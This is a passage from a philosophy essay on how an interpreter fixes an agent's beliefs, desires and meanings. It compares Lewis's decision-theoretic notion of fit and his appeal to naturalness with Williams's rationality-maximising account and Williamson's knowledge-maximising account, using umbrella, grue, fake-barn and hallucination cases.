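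Lewis preferred to settle Karl's beliefs and desires before his language, treating speech at first as one kind of behaviour among others. Suppose Karl and his neighbours sometimes shout "Ionlay!" The word means that a lion is present if, among other things, Karl wants to avoid shouting it unless there is a lion, believes his neighbours want the same, and comes to believe there is a lion when he hears it. So the interpreter doesn't have to start by assuming, as Davidson's does, that most of what Karl says is true.

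### The formal statement of fit

According to Elliott, Lewis later wrote in a letter that his 1974 paper was "too behaviouristic". In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis starts from inner states with typical causes and effects, and looks for contents that fit them. An intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. A state typically caused by round things in front of the eyes is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. It should then typically lead to the belief that something round is there. Elliott stresses this last step. A state that round things caused but that never affected belief in this way would be a much worse candidate.

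Lewis also gave a simplified mathematical version. It uses the following symbols, with *P* and *U* in place of Lewis's own letters.

- A world *w* is a complete way that things might be.
- *P*(*w*) is the probability that the agent gives to *w* before she has any evidence.
- *U*(*w*) is the utility of *w*, or how much she would value it.
- *e* is everything that her evidence tells her, and *a* is something she might do.

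When she learns *e*, she gives probability 0 to the worlds that *e* rules out and increases the others in proportion, so that they add up to 1. Her new probability for *w* is *P*(*w* | *e*). The expected utility of *a* is then

EU(*a* | *e*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *e* and *a*) × *U*(*w*),

where Σ means the sum over all worlds. *P* and *U* fit the agent if, for every *e* that she might receive, it would put her in a state that causes her to do something with the highest expected utility, given *e*. For acts that are signs of good news without bringing it about, Lewis preferred a different formula, but the two agree when the agent's acts tell her nothing about the state of the world, as with umbrellas and rain.

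The words "for every *e*" make this more demanding than the 1974 principles. Suppose Lena and her brother Max hear that the day will be dry, and both leave their umbrellas at home. If the forecast had been for rain, Lena would have taken hers and Max would not. They have had the same evidence and done the same thing, but no single pair of *P* and *U* fits them both. Elliott's example is a man who is afraid of clowns. He would run if he saw a red nose and silly shoes, and this is part of his fear even if the circus never comes to town.

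Elliott uses this to criticise Anandi Hattiangadi, who had described Lewis's constraints as voters. One voter ranks interpretations by how well Karl's beliefs match the evidence he has had, and another by how well they explain what he does. Neither ranking takes account of what Karl would have done if his evidence had been different, so together they would miss the fear of clowns. This is a fair criticism of the voting model as an account of fit, though Elliott admits that the 1974 paper suggests that model.

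### What fit leaves to the agent

An interpreter who looks for fit has to take account of all three parts of the agent's point of view: her evidence (*e*), her habits of drawing conclusions (part of *P*) and her values (in *U*). The habits belong to *P* because people who start with different probabilities draw different conclusions from the same trains.

*P* can also represent how the agent conceives of things. Thea, the shepherd, gives a high probability to worlds in which the star she sees at dusk and the star she sees at dawn are different bodies. There is no possible world in which Venus is distinct from Venus, so an interpreter who works with *P* cannot credit her with the absurd belief that it is, although a charitable interpreter could.

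Lewis applies the same approach to Kripke's character Pierre, who has heard of London only as "Londres" and thinks it is pretty. The ordinary report that Pierre believes London is pretty, like the report that Karl believes Bernard is sneaking about, depends partly on what is outside his head. The content Lewis assigns to Pierre's belief is that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty, and Lewis would assign the same content if that city had been Bristol. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls this the most explicit and well-developed internalist strategy he knows of. An internalist holds that what someone thinks, in the sense that matters for psychology, doesn't depend on which city the name refers to.

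Ada, the intuitionist, is harder to accommodate. Every sentence of the form "*p* or not *p*" is true in every possible world, so any *P* gives it probability 1. The interpreter has to treat Ada as certain of something she refuses to assert. Lewis lists limited logical ability among the things his simplified version leaves out, but that doesn't explain Ada, who refuses on principle and may be a better logician than her interpreter.

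### Why fit is not enough

Many different pairs of *P* and *U* can fit the same agent. Suppose Lena takes an umbrella whenever she has heard no forecast. On what we can call the sunny reading, she thinks the probability of rain is 0.2. Compared with leaving the umbrella at home, taking it gains her 10 if it rains and loses her 1 if the day is dry. Her expected gain from taking it is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

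On the rainy reading, she thinks the probability of rain is 0.8. She doesn't mind getting wet so much, so an umbrella gains her only 2.5 in rain. But she hates carrying one for nothing, and loses 4 if the day is dry. Her expected gain is

0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2.

Her interpreter might hope to tell which reading is right by watching her on mornings when she has heard a forecast. Suppose that, on both readings, she thinks the forecaster predicts rain before 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones.

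| What Lena has heard | Rain, sunny reading | Expected gain | Rain, rainy reading | Expected gain | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | Takes the umbrella |
| A forecast of rain | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.94 | 2.12 | Takes the umbrella |
| A forecast of dry weather | 0.06 | −0.35 | 0.50 | −0.75 | Leaves it at home |

She does the same thing on both readings every time. The reason is quite general. Let *s* be a state of the world, such as rain, that doesn't depend on what she does, and let *U*(*s*, *a*) be the value to her of doing *a* in that state. Now choose a positive number *f*(*s*) for each state, multiply the probability of the state by it, and divide the utilities in that state by it. As long as the new probabilities still add up to 1, every act has the same expected utility as before:

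Σ *f*(*s*)*P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *a*)/*f*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *a*).

In Lena's case, *f* is 4 for rain and ¼ for dry weather. When she hears a forecast, the expected gains on the two readings are no longer equal, but one is always a positive multiple of the other. That multiple is the same for raincoats, taxis and anything else she might choose, so her best option is the same on either reading.

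Offering her a bet doesn't help unless the interpreter makes a further assumption. Suppose she would win a pound if it rained and lose a pound if it didn't, and she turns the bet down. That seems to favour the sunny reading, on which she thinks rain unlikely. But she would also turn it down on the rainy reading if a pound were worth 0.25 to her on a wet day and 4 on a dry one, since

0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.6.

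This would be a peculiar attitude to money. But to rule it out, the interpreter has to assume that she values a pound equally in all weathers, and he can't learn that from her choices alone. Economists and philosophers have proved theorems that derive a unique *P* and *U* from an agent's preferences. Elliott points out that these theorems generally need idealised and unrealistic conditions, and denies that Lewis ever relied on the theorems.

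Lewis's own proof uses worlds that the agent can't tell apart. *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) illustrates it with Mary, who orders mushroom soup. She may want ordinary soup, or she may want soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking. Suppose that in two worlds Mary has exactly the same evidence and does the same things, but in one the soup is always soup, and in the other it is a kangaroo when unobserved. If we swap the probabilities of these worlds, and also their utilities, their total probability and average value stay the same. Every act keeps its expected utility, and the new interpretation fits Mary as well as the old one did. But on the new interpretation, she may be almost certain that her soup is a kangaroo when unobserved.

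### Strange goals or bad planning

Both readings of Lena assume that she acts sensibly on her beliefs and desires. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which gives the value to her of each outcome, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. An interpretation fits if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is what she would do in every situation.

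Perhaps Lena wants to stay dry and is good at getting what she wants. Or perhaps she wants to get wet but always does whatever serves her goals least. Or she may have a planner that ignores her goals and carries out π, in which case she could want anything. These interpretations all fit π perfectly. Watching her for longer won't help, because π already includes what she would do in situations that never arise.

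We can't rely on simplicity to pick out the right interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some of the absurd interpretations are about as simple as any that fit. The true account of a human being has to include her particular biases, so it may well be more complicated than these. They conclude that anyone who wants to infer an agent's goals has to make assumptions about her goals or her rationality that observation can't supply.

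Lewis makes such an assumption when he requires acts to have the highest expected utility. He would say that this requirement is part of what we mean by "desire". If a state in Lena's head always leads her to avoid getting wet, and does the same in people generally, it is hard to see why we should call it a desire to get wet. This is a good answer to the suggestion that she is perfectly perverse, but it helps less with ordinary failures. Suppose Max plans every Sunday to fill in his tax return and watches a film instead. He may want to get it done and be weak-willed, or he may not really want to do it. Common sense allows both, so the meaning of "desire" doesn't settle which is true. The requirement of rationality also doesn't settle whether the sunny or the rainy reading of Lena is right, since she chooses perfectly on both.

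### Mud, emeralds and sums

To narrow the choice, Lewis added limits on what people can believe and want, whatever role their states play. Elliott distinguishes three. The first is on basic desires. We can understand someone who wants a saucer of mud to put on her face, but not someone who craves it for its own sake. The second is on what people find plausible before they have any evidence, and it counts against worlds in which nature's regularities fail, such as Mary's world of kangaroos. The third excludes certain contents because the properties in them are too unnatural.

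The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" is an example of an unnatural property. On one version, a stone is grue if it is green and someone has examined it before midnight tonight, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Suppose Mira plans to dig for emeralds tomorrow because she wants a green stone. An interpreter could say that she expects tomorrow's emeralds to be grue, and therefore blue, as long as he also says that she wants a grue stone. Her plan makes sense on either interpretation, because the strange desire makes up for the strange belief.

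Lewis rules this out with naturalness, the degree to which a property marks a real similarity between things. Green things resemble one another more than grue things do, so, other things being equal, Mira believes that emeralds are green rather than grue. For the same reason, people who want a long life do not want "a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case a life lasting an even number of weeks".

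Lewis applies the same idea to arithmetic. Kripke had asked what makes it true that a student doing sums intends to add rather than "quadd". Quadding gives the same answers as adding unless either number is above some enormous limit, in which case the answer is always 5. The student has never met a number that large, and might give up if she did, so her dispositions may fit both intentions equally well. Lewis answers that she intends to add, because adding is the more natural operation and nothing about her counts against it. She could still intend to quadd. If she explicitly decided to start quadding tomorrow, for example, interpreting her as adding would be a bad fit.

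The limits are therefore presumptions that an agent's behaviour can outweigh. But Lewis thinks contents are whatever the best interpretation assigns, and naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation the best. So he doesn't regard the limit on unnatural contents as a discovery about human psychology, or as a hopeful guess that interpreters make about one another. Unlike agreement, naturalness doesn't vary with the interpreter. It doesn't vary with the agent either, so relying on it can mislead an interpreter about someone who sorts things in her own way. If a talking lion has one word for zebras, buffalo and tourists, a more natural property such as *large mammal* may seem a better meaning. To rule it out, the interpreter would have to notice that the lion never uses the word for other lions.

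### How much naturalness explains

Schwarz argues that naturalness matters much less to Lewis than most readers think, and that Lewis could have dropped it without much damage. A saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup, so naturalness can't explain why nobody craves mud. It also can't exclude every bizarre belief about human history, since many of these involve ordinary properties. Other limits must exclude such desires and beliefs, and Schwarz suspects that they might exclude the kangaroos too.

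He also proposes changing these other limits, which presuppose that people have roughly the same basic desires and expectations as we do. Lewis wanted to explain what makes it true that anyone desires anything, and he can't do that by mentioning our desires. Schwarz would replace the comparison with a list of specific limits, such as that people have no basic desire for mud. This would also remove the dependence on the interpreter that was a problem for Grandy's principle, because everyone would use the same list.

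A list seems less promising as a replacement for naturalness. If it rules out the belief that soup turns into a kangaroo when unobserved, it must also rule out the belief that tea turns into a walrus, and so on without end. We could cover all these cases by saying that people expect things to go on in much the same way when nobody is looking. But grue emeralds also go on being grue, so we need to say which ways of going on count as the same. Lewis introduced naturalness to answer that question. Schwarz may still be right that the answer doesn't have to come from physics. Lewis thought that physicists would ultimately discover which properties are natural, and Schwarz doubts that common sense gives their discoveries any such role in determining what we believe.

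Part of the dispute is about words rather than attitudes. Williams explains in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* that in the early 1980s Lewis began to favour theories of a language that give its words more natural referents. "Fit" has another meaning in that discussion, where a theory fits if it pairs each sentence with the right content. Schwarz argues that Lewis was only working out someone else's view, and that Lewis himself held that the meanings of sentences depend on the beliefs and intentions of the people who use them. Brian Weatherson also argues against the usual reading in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride claim to have decisive evidence that Lewis did hold the view about natural referents, but Schwarz replied that he is not convinced.

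Elliott thinks that naturalness is one limit among several and mostly a distraction. The umbrella example supports his view. Rain, umbrellas and getting wet are equally natural on both readings of Lena, so naturalness gives the interpreter no reason to prefer either. The limit on what people find plausible is more useful. If it has rained on 20 of the last 100 mornings, anyone who learns from experience roughly as we do will expect rain about one morning in five, so the interpreter should prefer the sunny reading. But Lena may be a gloomy person who always expects rain and doesn't much mind it. If so, the interpreter has replaced her standards with more common ones, and her use of umbrellas won't reveal the mistake.

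### Near-enough rationality

Elliott argues that Lewis never said the correct interpretation makes an agent as rational as possible, though many philosophers have read him that way. Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are whatever states come close enough to playing the roles that common sense gives them. Common sense includes the fact that people make mistakes, so an interpretation that made Karl perfectly rational would usually be wrong. Lewis wrote in 1994 that rationality can help to define belief even if it is only "imperfect, near-enough rationality".

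Suppose one person, Rosa, makes both judgements that Kahneman and Tversky collected from different people, and thinks a man more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer. No probability function can represent her judgements. An interpreter who aimed to make Rosa as rational as possible would have to look for another meaning for "lawyer" or some hidden reason for her answer. On Elliott's reading of Lewis, an interpreter can accept that she believes what she appears to believe, provided that common sense allows for such mistakes.

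Elliott adds that, for Lewis, people can fall short of perfect rationality in two ways. Rosa's mistake may be one that common sense expects of anybody, or her states may work differently from other people's, so that they don't do what beliefs and desires normally do. The textual case for this reading is strong, since Lewis said repeatedly that probability functions were an idealisation. The drawback is that the formal statement of fit is precise because it assumes perfect rationality, and Lewis never supplied a version for people like Rosa or said how near is near enough. Knowing that people are more or less rational doesn't help an interpreter decide whether Max is weak-willed or simply doesn't want to do his taxes.

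### Karl and others of his kind

In his postscripts to the 1974 paper, Lewis gave up the idea that Karl's beliefs depend only on facts about Karl. He compares Karl with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A normal 58C in a certain state has the number 6099241494 stored in register 17. A 58C with a factory defect can be in the same state even though the state no longer has its usual effects. Lewis says that the defective calculator also has the number stored in register 17, because that state counts as storing the number in calculators of its kind.

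He thinks the same holds for people. The interpreter should look for the scheme that works best for Karl's kind as a whole, including people as they might have been, and apply it to him. Karl may then believe that he is a fool even if nothing he does would suggest it to someone who studied only him. He believes it because he is in a state that normally plays the role of that belief in human beings.

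This helps with people who can't act. A completely paralysed man will do nothing, no matter what he learns, so an interpreter with only his behaviour to go on could attribute almost anything to him. Lewis can say that the man believes it is raining because his brain is in the state that this belief normally involves. A similar argument applies to McGinn's brain in a vat. If it is a human brain, its states should have the contents they normally have in people. Lewis can then agree with McGinn that it falsely believes there is something round and red in front of it, whatever the electrodes are doing.

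Lewis's rule is harder to accept when it is applied to an unusual individual. Suppose that a brain state follows forecasts of rain and normally makes people take their umbrellas. In Otto it also follows forecasts of rain, but he leaves his umbrella at home, puts on sandals and hangs out his washing. An interpreter who studied only Otto might decide that he expects a dry day. By Lewis's rule, Otto believes that it will rain, but his belief has the wrong effects. That may be right if Otto looks up at the clouds, says he knows it is going to pour and can't explain the sandals. It is much less plausible if he says the day will be dry, bets on it and is astonished to find his washing wet. In that case, everything in Otto's own point of view counts against the belief, and the only reason to attribute it to him is how other people's brains work.

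Lewis saw the difficulty and tried to respect two intuitions. Karl's beliefs seem to belong to Karl, so it is odd that they should depend on what causes what in somebody else. But it also seems that a belief can occasionally fail to have its normal effects. Lewis noted that these exceptions can't be very common, since a state that lacked those effects in most people would not have that belief's role. This limits how many people the rule can misrepresent, but the rule can still misrepresent Otto, who is one of the exceptions.

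A possible remedy is to compare Otto with a narrower group than the human species. He may also belong to a small group of people whose brains are wired like his, and in that group the state may normally go with expecting a dry day. Lewis admits that it may be unclear which group counts as someone's kind. If different groups lead to different results, he says, what the person believes is to that extent indeterminate. We could then credit Otto only with the beliefs that every group supports or, more daringly, with all the beliefs that any group supports, including both that it will rain and that it won't.

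Lewis also considers the possibility that people's brains differ so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl, as he is and as he might have been. The interpreter would then have to rely on how Karl himself would respond to different evidence, and on the limits on what he can believe and want. Those limits come from what we know about people, so they would be much less secure for a creature that was not a person. For example, craving mud for its own sake would be unintelligible in Karl but might make sense in a creature that had evolved to live in mud.

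## Maximising rationality or knowledge instead of truth

Lewis proposed a mix of constraints on interpreting what people believe and want, but never said how much weight each should have. Two later theories use a single standard instead. In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2021) proposes that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that makes her most rational. Timothy Williamson proposed in 2007 that it is the one on which she knows most. Both standards differ from truth, since an agent can be very rational but mostly wrong, or have many true beliefs but know very little.

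### Beliefs that are coherent but unreasonable

An agent is structurally rational if her attitudes fit together, meaning that her beliefs are consistent and she does what she believes will get her what she wants. She is substantively rational if she also responds well to reasons, believing what her evidence supports and wanting things there is some reason to want.

Siantonas describes a case that Williams uses to show that an interpreter must consider more than structural rationality. Lucy, who lives in Leeds several centuries ago, has looked at a house in York and is now back home signing a contract to buy it. We would say she believes that the house is standing in York and wants to own it. But suppose an interpreter says she believes that nothing exists beyond what she can currently see, hear or affect. On this interpretation, she expects the house to be there when she arrives on Tuesday,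 and she signs because she wants to sleep in it that night. These beliefs are consistent, she revises them correctly as she travels, and signing is a sensible way to get what she wants. An interpreter who cares only about structural rationality therefore can't reject this interpretation. Williams can, because nobody with Lucy's experience ought to think that York has vanished.

Williams also has to reject a less extreme reading, on which Lucy has no opinion about whether the house exists while she is away. To rule this out, it must be unreasonable for her not to believe that the house exists, not merely reasonable for her to believe it. A sceptic who thinks that people may always suspend judgement would therefore have to reject the theory. Williams leaves the details of what is reasonable to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief.

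If most recent mornings have been dry, the same standard favours the sunny reading of Lena, on which she thinks rain is unlikely. Lewis's limit on what people find plausible also favoured that reading, but it was based on how people generally do learn from experience rather than how they ought to.

Pautz (2021) illustrates Williams's theory with a prehistoric woman called Sally, who has no language. She sees a ripe tomato and picks it. An interpreter could explain this by saying she believes a lump of mud is there and wants to eat mud. But seeing something red and round gives her no reason to believe mud is there, and she has no reason to want to eat it. Williams can therefore reject this interpretation without a list of forbidden desires. He accepts, however, that to interpret an alien mind we would need an account of what is rational for aliens, or a theory of rationality that presupposes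 nothing about human beings, and he says we have neither to hand.

### Why "red" means red

We can adapt Davidson's example of Rome and the area 100 miles south of it to the word "red". Suppose Sally watches some balls fly past and concludes, "All red balls turn upwards." On the twisted reading, "red" applies to places 100 miles south of something red, and likewise for "ball" and "turns upwards". Her sentence is true on this reading whenever it is true on the ordinary one.

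Williams (2021) explains in *Reply to Critics* what is wrong with readings of this kind. Sally is trying to explain what she has seen. The redness of the balls could help explain why they turned upwards, but the fact that a place is 100 miles south of something red explains nothing about what happens there. The ordinary reading makes her respond better to her evidence, because it has her accept a reasonable hypothesis instead of a useless one, so "red" means *red*. Lewis appealed directly to naturalness to exclude twisted readings, whereas Williams appeals to what makes an explanation good.

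Dickie, a critic of Williams's book, objects that this works only in a cooperative world. She imagines that a demon with a tennis racquet knocks the balls about on a whim, and the red ones happen to go up. Their colour explains nothing, so Sally's hypothesis seems no better if "red" means *red* than if it means something else. Williams replies that the hypothesis is still the best explanation of Sally's data. The data are biased, but she has reasoned well from them, and a good explanation need not be true.

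Dickie could answer that a property can't contribute to a good explanation in a world where it never affects anything. Williams replies that the demon's world is abnormal. He favours Alvin Plantinga's account of justification, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a properly functioning system that aims at truth and reliably reaches it in normal circumstances. Sally's way of reasoning passes this test even though it fails in the demon's world, where she can't detect the demon. Her beliefs therefore keep both their content and their justification.

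### Where interpretation starts

An interpreter can't judge whether Sally's beliefs fit her evidence until he knows what her evidence is. If it includes what she sees, then her perceptions must already have content, which Williams explains by biological function. He compares perception with a thermostat that contains a strip of two metals. The strip bends as the temperature changes, and the thermostat works properly only if a particular temperature produces each amount of bending. That is why the shape of the strip represents a temperature. Similarly, a state of Sally's visual system represents something red and round if its function is to respond to red, round things, and a state that controls her arm represents the movement it has the function of producing.

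Williams doesn't think this account works for beliefs and desires. Someone may believe, on excellent evidence, that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, and it may still fall down overnight. Her belief is then false, although nothing in her has malfunctioned. Someone else may want world peace but have too little influence to bring it about. Some philosophers hope that a more complicated account of function will cover such cases. Williams uses function only to determine what an agent perceives and what she sets out to do. He then looks for the beliefs and desires that most rationally connect the two.

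Pautz objects that this leaves out conscious experience. He argues as follows.

1. When Sally looks at the tomato, it looks to her as though something reddish and round is there, and this content is inseparable from what her experience is like.
2. What her experience is like depends only on what is going on inside her.
3. So her experience has a content that doesn't depend on her surroundings or her ancestors.

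Pautz thinks Sally has a reason to believe that something round is there simply because it looks that way to her. He also thinks this explains why some attitudes are so hard to resist. We can hardly help believing that something is red and round and right in front of us when it seems to be, or wanting terrible pain to stop. According to Pautz, experiences by their nature give us reasons, and beliefs and desires by their nature tend to follow reasons.

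Pautz and Williams disagree about a creature with no history. Suppose some particles come together by chance and form an exact duplicate of Sally in a world with no other living things. If Pautz is right, the duplicate has the same experience as Sally and the same reason to believe that something round is there. Williams denies that she has this reason, because nothing in her has a function. He also denies that her experience has a content of its own. He admits that he has to make an effort not to attribute content to her, but he has to make the same effort not to think that something red is *supposed* to trigger her experience. If functions come from history, it is a mistake to think that, and he thinks attributing content to her is the same mistake. This won't persuade anyone who is inclined to attribute content to her but not functions. Williams also concedes that he has no theory of conscious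 experience.

Like McGinn, Pautz starts closer to the agent's own evidence, because he begins with how things seem to her. But an interpreter who knew only the physical facts would need to know which physical states give an experience which content, and Pautz acknowledges that philosophers have found it difficult to say. Williams at least tells the interpreter to look at what the parts of the agent's visual system evolved to respond to.

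Pautz also objects that Williams's account makes people's beliefs depend on facts hidden from them. Suppose we think in an inner code, and the code words for red and green swap places throughout your head for ten seconds. Grass and tomatoes look the same to you as before, and you keep saying the same things about them. If each code word keeps its usual meaning, you believe for ten seconds that grass looks red, without noticing. Pautz finds it obvious that your beliefs haven't changed.

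In reply, Williams gives up the claim that an agent has beliefs only if each one corresponds to a separate inner state. But he still thinks that what goes on inside her matters, because of an imagined machine called Blockhead, which looks up its response to every possible input in an enormous table. If someone asks it the time, it finds the question in the table and produces the words "It is 10 a.m." Blockhead might behave exactly as a person would, but Williams thinks it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, even if it somehow had a person's conscious experiences.

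### Judging a stranger by her face

Williamson thinks rationality connects our thoughts with the world too loosely. Siantonas illustrates this with a woman who vaguely remembers an acquaintance and thinks, "He had red hair." She once knew a red-haired man called Robbie. Another red-haired man, Bob, is sitting in a café across the road, but she has never seen him. People may reasonably trust their memories, so her belief seems reasonable whichever man she means. But she can know that he had red hair only if she means Robbie.

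Siantonas defends Williams by suggesting that memories of red hair normally come from seeing red hair, so a belief about Bob would have the wrong source and be less rational. This gives the right answer, but it makes rationality depend on a belief's history, which the believer may be unable to check. If Williams accepts this defence, he can't also claim that rationality, unlike knowledge, is always accessible from the agent's own point of view.

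Williamson developed his theory to answer philosophers who doubt our most ordinary judgements, such as that there are mountains. He wanted to explain why people's beliefs tend to be right. Evolution doesn't explain this by itself, because false beliefs can lead to the same behaviour as true ones. An early human who wants to drink and thinks there is an oasis to the north will walk north. So will one who wants to be in the audience of the BBC's political debate programme *Question Time* and thinks it is being filmed there. If he also thinks that people drink to show that they are ready to ask a question, he will drink at the oasis and survive just as well.

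We can construct such a reading for anyone by pairing each proposition *P* with an arbitrary substitute *P*\*. Suppose the agent wants *P* and believes that doing *A* will bring it about, when *A* will really bring about *P*\*, which is what is good for him. He does *A* and flourishes, although he is wrong about what *A* will achieve. Natural selection therefore can't explain why our ancestors had beliefs about oases and not about television. Williamson concludes that beliefs are by nature connected with the believer's surroundings, and asks what the connection is.

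The connection might be causal, since television had no effect on our ancestors. But Williamson thinks this is too vague. If you see a photograph of an Alpine valley on your computer, you think about the valley. You don't automatically think about the glaciers that carved it or the liquid crystal in the screen, though these also helped cause what you see. The connection might instead be that most beliefs are true. Williamson rejects this with the following case.

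A man decides he can tell strangers' life stories from their faces. He looks at a woman called Elsie and thinks, "She's dark-haired, she's a nurse, and she has Greek and British ancestors." He can see her hair, but he guesses the rest and gets it wrong. Another woman, Imogen, happens to fit the whole description, but she is standing behind Elsie, where he can't see her.

| What he thinks | If he means Elsie | If he means Imogen |
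|---|---|---|
| She is dark-haired | True, and he knows it | True, but he doesn't know it |
| She is a nurse | False | True, but he doesn't know it |
| She has Greek and British ancestors | False | True, but he doesn't know it |

He is obviously thinking about Elsie, even though he would have three true beliefs instead of one if he meant Imogen. Williamson says this is because Elsie is the one he is in a position to know about. Taking him to mean Elsie credits him with one piece of knowledge instead of none. By the same reasoning, Hana means Gödel and not Schmidt.

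Williamson then changes the example to make it harder for the causal theory. Suppose Imogen once helped to give Elsie plastic surgery. Imogen is now one of the causes of the face that the man is reading, but he still isn't thinking about her. The principle of humanity also gives the right answer here, since someone in the man's place would be very unlikely to have beliefs about a woman he couldn't see. But it relies on a comparison with us, and few of us would try to guess a stranger's ancestry from her face. Williamson's approach doesn't need this comparison, because it depends only on what the man could know.

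A theory that maximises knowledge also has to explain why people have any false beliefs. Williamson says that we should maximise knowledge, not minimise ignorance, and that people are ignorant of a great deal. Siantonas objects that this explains why the man has no belief about Elsie's real job, but not why he has a false one. Siantonas instead explains the false belief by requiring a concept to have the same content in every belief it belongs to. If "she" means Elsie when the man notices her hair, it also means Elsie when he guesses her job. If the interpreter changed what the man means by "nurse" to make the guess true, the man would lose what he knows about other nurses. Some sets of beliefs can't all be knowledge however we interpret them. If Tom accepts "All bloofs are verns", "All verns are miggles" and "Some bloofs are not miggles", at least one of his beliefs is false, whatever the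 words mean.

### Two pink sweets and a hallucination

Siantonas reports an objection from a philosopher called Martin. Lucy is looking at two identical pink sweets. She singles out the one on the left and thinks, "That's pink." She has no other thoughts about either sweet. She can see that both are pink, so she would know that her thought was true whichever one she meant. Maximising knowledge therefore doesn't favour either interpretation, although she clearly means the sweet on the left.

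Williamson replies that something in Lucy's head must have singled out the sweet on the left. He describes this as opening a mental file that collects information from that sweet. The file contains only one belief so far, but could easily have contained more. For example, if someone had asked her where the sweet was, she would have said, and known, that it was on the left. So in situations very like the actual one, she knows more if she means the left sweet. Williamson thinks reference is a natural relation, and that it would be unnatural for her to mean the left sweet in all those situations and the right one in the actual situation. This answer works, but it requires him to count knowledge that Lucy would have had in similar situations but doesn't actually have.

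Aidan McGlynn describes a case in which no interpretation gives the agent any knowledge. Lucy has taken a hallucinogenic drug and seems to see several people. Only one of them, Helen, is real. Lucy happens to look towards Helen and thinks, "She's tall, she's freckled, she has green eyes," all of which is true. McGlynn says that Lucy is thinking about Helen but doesn't know any of these things. She might easily have attended to one of the hallucinations instead and formed false beliefs in the same way.

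Siantonas thinks Williamson's answer to Martin can be extended to this case. If the drug wore off while Lucy was looking at Helen, she would go on adding beliefs to the same file, and those beliefs would be knowledge. McGlynn had anticipated such an answer and admitted he had no counterexample to it, but he objected that knowledge no longer explained why Lucy was thinking about Helen. Lucy could come to know about Helen through this file only because she was already thinking about her, and she was presumably doing so because light from Helen was reaching her eyes.

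Siantonas replies that Imogen's surgical work also contributed to what the man saw, yet the man wasn't thinking about her. If he walked on and met Imogen, he would open a new file for her. Siantonas concludes that knowledge shows which causes matter. But this reply depends on which file a new belief would go into. McGlynn could say that Lucy would put her later beliefs about Helen into the old file because that file was about Helen from the start. Siantonas has shown that reference and possible knowledge go together in these cases, but not that the knowledge explains the reference.

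Siantonas adds a difficulty of his own. Suppose a stronger drug also stops signals from Lucy's eyes reaching the visual part of her brain. One of the people she hallucinates happens to look like Helen, who is standing in front of her. This time, Siantonas says, Lucy isn't thinking about Helen. But she could just as easily not have taken this drug and seen Helen clearly. Williamson therefore needs to explain why the nearby possibility of knowledge counts after the first drug but not after the second.

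### What an agent would know in normal circumstances

Siantonas also argues that counting actual knowledge makes the meanings of words change too easily. In the example, a traveller called Rogier visits a country where the barns have an unusual style, and coins the word "barnia" for them. On his first day he sees 16. Unknown to him, they are all fakes, with a front wall and nothing behind it. Later he sees real barns in the same style. On the fourth day he looks behind one of the fakes and immediately says, "This is not a barnia."

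On the first evening Rogier thinks that he has seen 16 barnias and that all barnias are barns. If the word covers only real barns, he is wrong about all 16. If it covers fakes too, he is right about the 16 and wrong only about the general claim. He knows more on the second reading, so Williamson's theory favours it. By the end of the trip, when he carefully refuses to call any fake a barnia, he knows more on the first reading, so the theory favours that one instead. But Rogier never decided to change what he meant, and when he saw what was behind the wall, he thought he had been mistaken.

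Williamson could count everything Rogier comes to know over his life. But then, if Rogier had died on the first evening, he would have meant something different by "barnia" all that day, even though he had thought and done exactly the same things. Siantonas thinks this is absurd, and that the meaning depends on how Rogier was already disposed to use the word.

He therefore proposes that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which she is best disposed to know, that is, on which she knows most across normal circumstances. If *K*(*i*, *c*) is the number of her beliefs that are knowledge in circumstances *c* under interpretation *i*, then Williamson's basic theory selects the interpretation with the highest *K*(*i*, actual circumstances). Siantonas's theory selects the one with the highest total

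Σ *K*(*i*, *c*),

where *c* ranges over normal circumstances. This is only a sketch, since he doesn't say how to weigh one set of circumstances against another. If the interpreter counts states in the agent's brain, the number is at least finite, so he avoids the endless lists of true beliefs about a parcel.

Maximising knowledge and maximising truth give different results when something goes wrong. Suppose a woman's phone has frozen at 9.30, and she looks at it at 10.30. Maximising truth favours the reading on which she believes it is 10.30. But that belief would only be a guess, so she doesn't know the time on either reading. Someone who believes her phone will usually know the time, unlike someone who adds an hour to it, so the woman believes it is 9.30. Similarly, Lucy would know about Helen if the first drug were not interfering. After the second drug, her experience might normally have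 come from any woman who looked like that, so nothing connects it with Helen in particular.

Siantonas calls an event normal if it needs no special explanation. A working clock shows the right time because that is how clocks work, but if a clock is wrong, we look for a fault. On this definition, normal circumstances don't have to be common. A family may normally meet at Christmas even if illness or snow has prevented it in most years.

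McGlynn and other critics find this notion too vague to rely on. Those who use it have to say that winning a lottery is normal and that lies and stopped clocks are not, although people lie far more often than they win lotteries. Siantonas answers that somebody has to win and that your winning needs no special explanation, whereas lies deceive people only because speakers are normally sincere. This is convincing about clocks, but less so about Rogier. If builders in that country have put up fake barns for centuries, it isn't clear why a fake barn there needs a special explanation when a real one doesn't.

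### A brain in a vat and a man from a swamp

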